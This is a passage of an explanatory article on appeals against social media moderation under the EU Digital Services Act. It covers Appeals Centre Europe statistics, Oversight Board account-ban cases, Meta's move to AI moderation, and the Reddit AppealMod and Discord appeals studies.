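People who pursue a dispute this far probably have better cases than most, so this rate doesn't mean that platforms get three-quarters of their decisions wrong. Many of them also want the platform to take down somebody else's post rather than restore something of their own. An earlier report, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), separates the two groups for the year to March 2026, when the overall rate was 59%.

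| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own post restored | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Own account restored | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Someone else's post removed | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |

Sullivan and colleagues also argue that the way platforms pay for these disputes encourages quantity over quality, and they call for empirical research on the effects. Their argument is a reason to check the dispute bodies' decisions, but it is not evidence that the decisions are wrong.

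For most users in the table, no independent reviewer looked at the case. When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can decide in the user's favour by default, and 72% of its decisions that year were default decisions. The user formally wins but doesn't learn whether the platform was right. The problem continued in the year to September 2026, when the centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

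Platforms sometimes tell the Appeals Centre that they cannot find the content, even though, according to the centre, the user has supplied all the details the platforms had agreed were necessary. In some suspension cases, they have argued that repeated sharing of possibly violating content falls outside Article 21, which the centre disputes. YouTube maintains that the DSA does not cover comments.

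Even when a user wins after a proper review, the platform may not restore the post. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed a nude picture even though it was blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Appeals Centre agreed, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. But the centre still lacks consistent data on how often platforms carry out its decisions. One group of more than 1,000 decisions concerned hate speech that three civil society organisations wanted removed. About two-thirds went against the platforms, but the centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

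In the year to March, it issued decisions in 65 days on average, and it says it has since cut two weeks from the process. That may be fast enough for a photographer's portfolio, but not for somebody like Latour.

### Losing an account

Users have the most at stake when their accounts are banned, and the table shows that outside review has worked worst in these cases. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was the Oversight Board's first decision on a permanent ban. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board upheld the ban but had "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts in general.

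More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said they had never learned why they lost their accounts, or had been unable to appeal. Many also suspected that no human had been involved, even in the appeal. The Board did not investigate each story, and satisfied users had little reason to write in, so the comments can't show how common these experiences are. But they closely match what Carolina Are heard from people who had lost accounts.

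The Board cannot take up those people's cases because its rules don't allow users to appeal lost accounts. It considered this ban only because Meta referred the case.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it disables accounts in two ways. Under the strikes system, violations add up over a year, leading to warnings and restrictions, until the account reaches a threshold. For the most serious violations, Meta can act after a single post and judges each case individually, which it says allows it to "remain flexible and respond swiftly to high-risk accounts". The Board criticised this two-part approach as lacking transparency and consistency in its summary, *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*.

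The process can be uneven for victims as well. In the journalist's case, Meta reviewed the threats together only after she complained to employees she knew.

The Board wants platforms to let users give written reasons for an appeal and to prioritise human review in "edge cases". In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and fellow practitioners from the Integrity Institute go further, recommending mandatory human review before a platform permanently bans any established account run by a person. They leave out other accounts because one person with a script can create hundreds of them per second, and a platform that promised human review for them all would spend much of its money on bots.

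### How much does software decide?

In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside contractors and more on advanced AI to enforce its rules. It had begun testing tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta promised to deploy the new systems only after seeing them "consistently perform better than our current methods". Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) confirms that deployment has begun.

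According to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*, Meta expects the change to reduce wrongful removals as well as catch more violations, and says people will still play a large role in account appeals. RTÉ reported that Meta has also introduced an AI assistant that can show users why Meta took their content down.

Better software could well prevent some of the mistakes that users complain about. A language model is more likely than a word filter to recognize that Latour was quoting an insult rather than making one. Some users also won't mind software replacing the contractors, whom participants in Pan and colleagues' survey considered much less impartial than an algorithm. But outsiders can't easily check whether the new systems perform better, so Skeadas and colleagues want platforms to publish their AI error rates and how often they reverse decisions. "A large role"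 in account appeals could also mean that people read every appeal or only the difficult ones, and the phrase doesn't cover appeals over single posts.

In October 2026, the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement opposed to President Trump, went down on the day of its nationwide demonstrations. Meta apologised. According to Ballweber (2026), in *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte*, a spokesperson said an AI system had detected unusually high activity and flagged the account as a possible bot. The organisers rejected this explanation and accused Meta of censorship. The account was back within hours, but it had been down for much of the day.

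A European user who objects to automation can find out from the statement of reasons whether software was involved, and can insist that software alone does not decide the complaint. In *Challenge Decisions on Social Media. Human Review Guaranteed*, Appeals Centre Europe also promises a decision "made by people, not machines". None of this gives users a say in whether or how software judges their posts in the first place.

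### What human review costs

Reddit's volunteer moderators already review appeals, and they struggle with the workload. A moderator may spend a long time investigating an appeal that took a banned user seconds to send, and some appeals are abusive. Atreja and colleagues built a system called AppealMod to shift some of the effort to the user.

AppealMod hides a new appeal from the moderators and sends the user a form with questions about the behaviour that led to the ban and about the community's norms. Once the user has answered, the moderators can see the appeal and talk to the user directly, and they make the decision themselves.

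The researchers tested AppealMod for four months in r/pics, a Reddit community with more than 29 million users. They randomly split the people who appealed between the new process and the existing one. About 70% of those given the form abandoned their appeals, including 91.3% of those who had used toxic language. Moderators therefore saw only 30% of the initial appeals in that group, yet they granted roughly as many as in the control group. If every Reddit community had the same result, moderators would see 75,000 of the 250,000 appeals that Atreja and colleagues estimate users make in a year.

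A form could also put off people with good cases. Atreja and colleagues cite research in which users considered filing harassment reports burdensome and ineffective. The similar number of successful appeals is reassuring, but some people with good cases could still have given up. Suppose moderators would grant ten appeals under the old process. With the form, three of those ten people might give up, while three people who would otherwise have failed might succeed because the questions helped them make their case. The total would still be ten, but three people with good cases would have lost their chance.

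When judging appeals, moderators also look for signs that a banned user has reflected on the behaviour and understands the community's norms. That suits people who broke a rule and regret it. Someone who did nothing wrong, or who thinks the rule is unfair, may see little point in answering and drop out, as trolls do.

The Commission criticized Meta's system for reporting illegal content because it required too much effort. Reporting a post took 11 to 20 clicks, and the Commission found that many users gave up. Meta has agreed to make the reporting tool accessible within two clicks. This is compatible with AppealMod's approach, because AppealMod collects information that moderators need anyway, whereas extra clicks give reviewers no useful information. A large platform could use a similar form to make human review affordable, but it would need to check who drops out, for example by having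 people review a random sample of abandoned appeals.

### Who can change the rule or the software?

With Meta's new form, Lance Brown Eyes could attach his driving licence and perhaps get his name back sooner, but that would not help the next person with a similar surname. The DSA requires the platform to reverse a wrong decision, but its Articles 17, 20 and 21 don't require it to look for other people with the same problem.

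Out-of-court review has a similar limit. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions the platform makes on human rights grounds. A user in Serafino's position would therefore probably lose. The centre's decisions also don't include general observations about policy.

Organisations that pool many cases can achieve more. The Slovak organisation digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma people, migrants and other groups, and the Appeals Centre found that 84% of those it reviewed broke the platforms' rules. Nearly all contained hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platforms had not assessed. The centre passed such examples to the Commission for a report on systemic risks, meaning harms that arise from how a platform works as a whole. The DSA obliges the largest platforms to reduce these risks, and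 Article 35 lists changes to moderation processes and algorithms among the possible measures. Users' complaints can affect the software in this way, although regulators and organisations carry out most of the work.

So far the centre's examples concern posts that platforms wrongly left up. People who think platforms remove too much could pool their cases in the same way, but unequal treatment is harder to prove. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its account bans often hit queer and progressive users. A list of banned accounts cannot establish whether Meta treats users unequally, since it doesn't show how Meta treated comparable accounts with other views. Only Meta has the full data for that comparison, and Articles 17, 20 and 21 give users who complain of inconsistency no right to see it.

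The Oversight Board can address the rules directly. It has set out principles for account bans that Meta could adopt for everyone. But Meta has bound itself only to the Board's rulings on individual cases and can decline its policy recommendations. The Commission has more power, as its agreement with Meta shows, but users will get the text box almost three years after the Commission opened that case in April 2024.

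Smaller communities can act faster because the people who hear appeals often write the rules too. Lee, Doan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 moderators of communities on the chat platform Discord for *Mapping Community Appeals Systems*. These moderators use appeals both to correct mistakes and to judge whether a banned user is ready to return, and they describe a process meant to give users a voice. This process puts more strain on the moderators. The study did not ask banned users whether they felt heard.

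Large platforms may find this flexibility hard to copy. Lee and colleagues cite Keller's argument that laws such as the DSA push platforms towards moderation they can document for an auditor, which tends to be more rigid and less sensitive to context.
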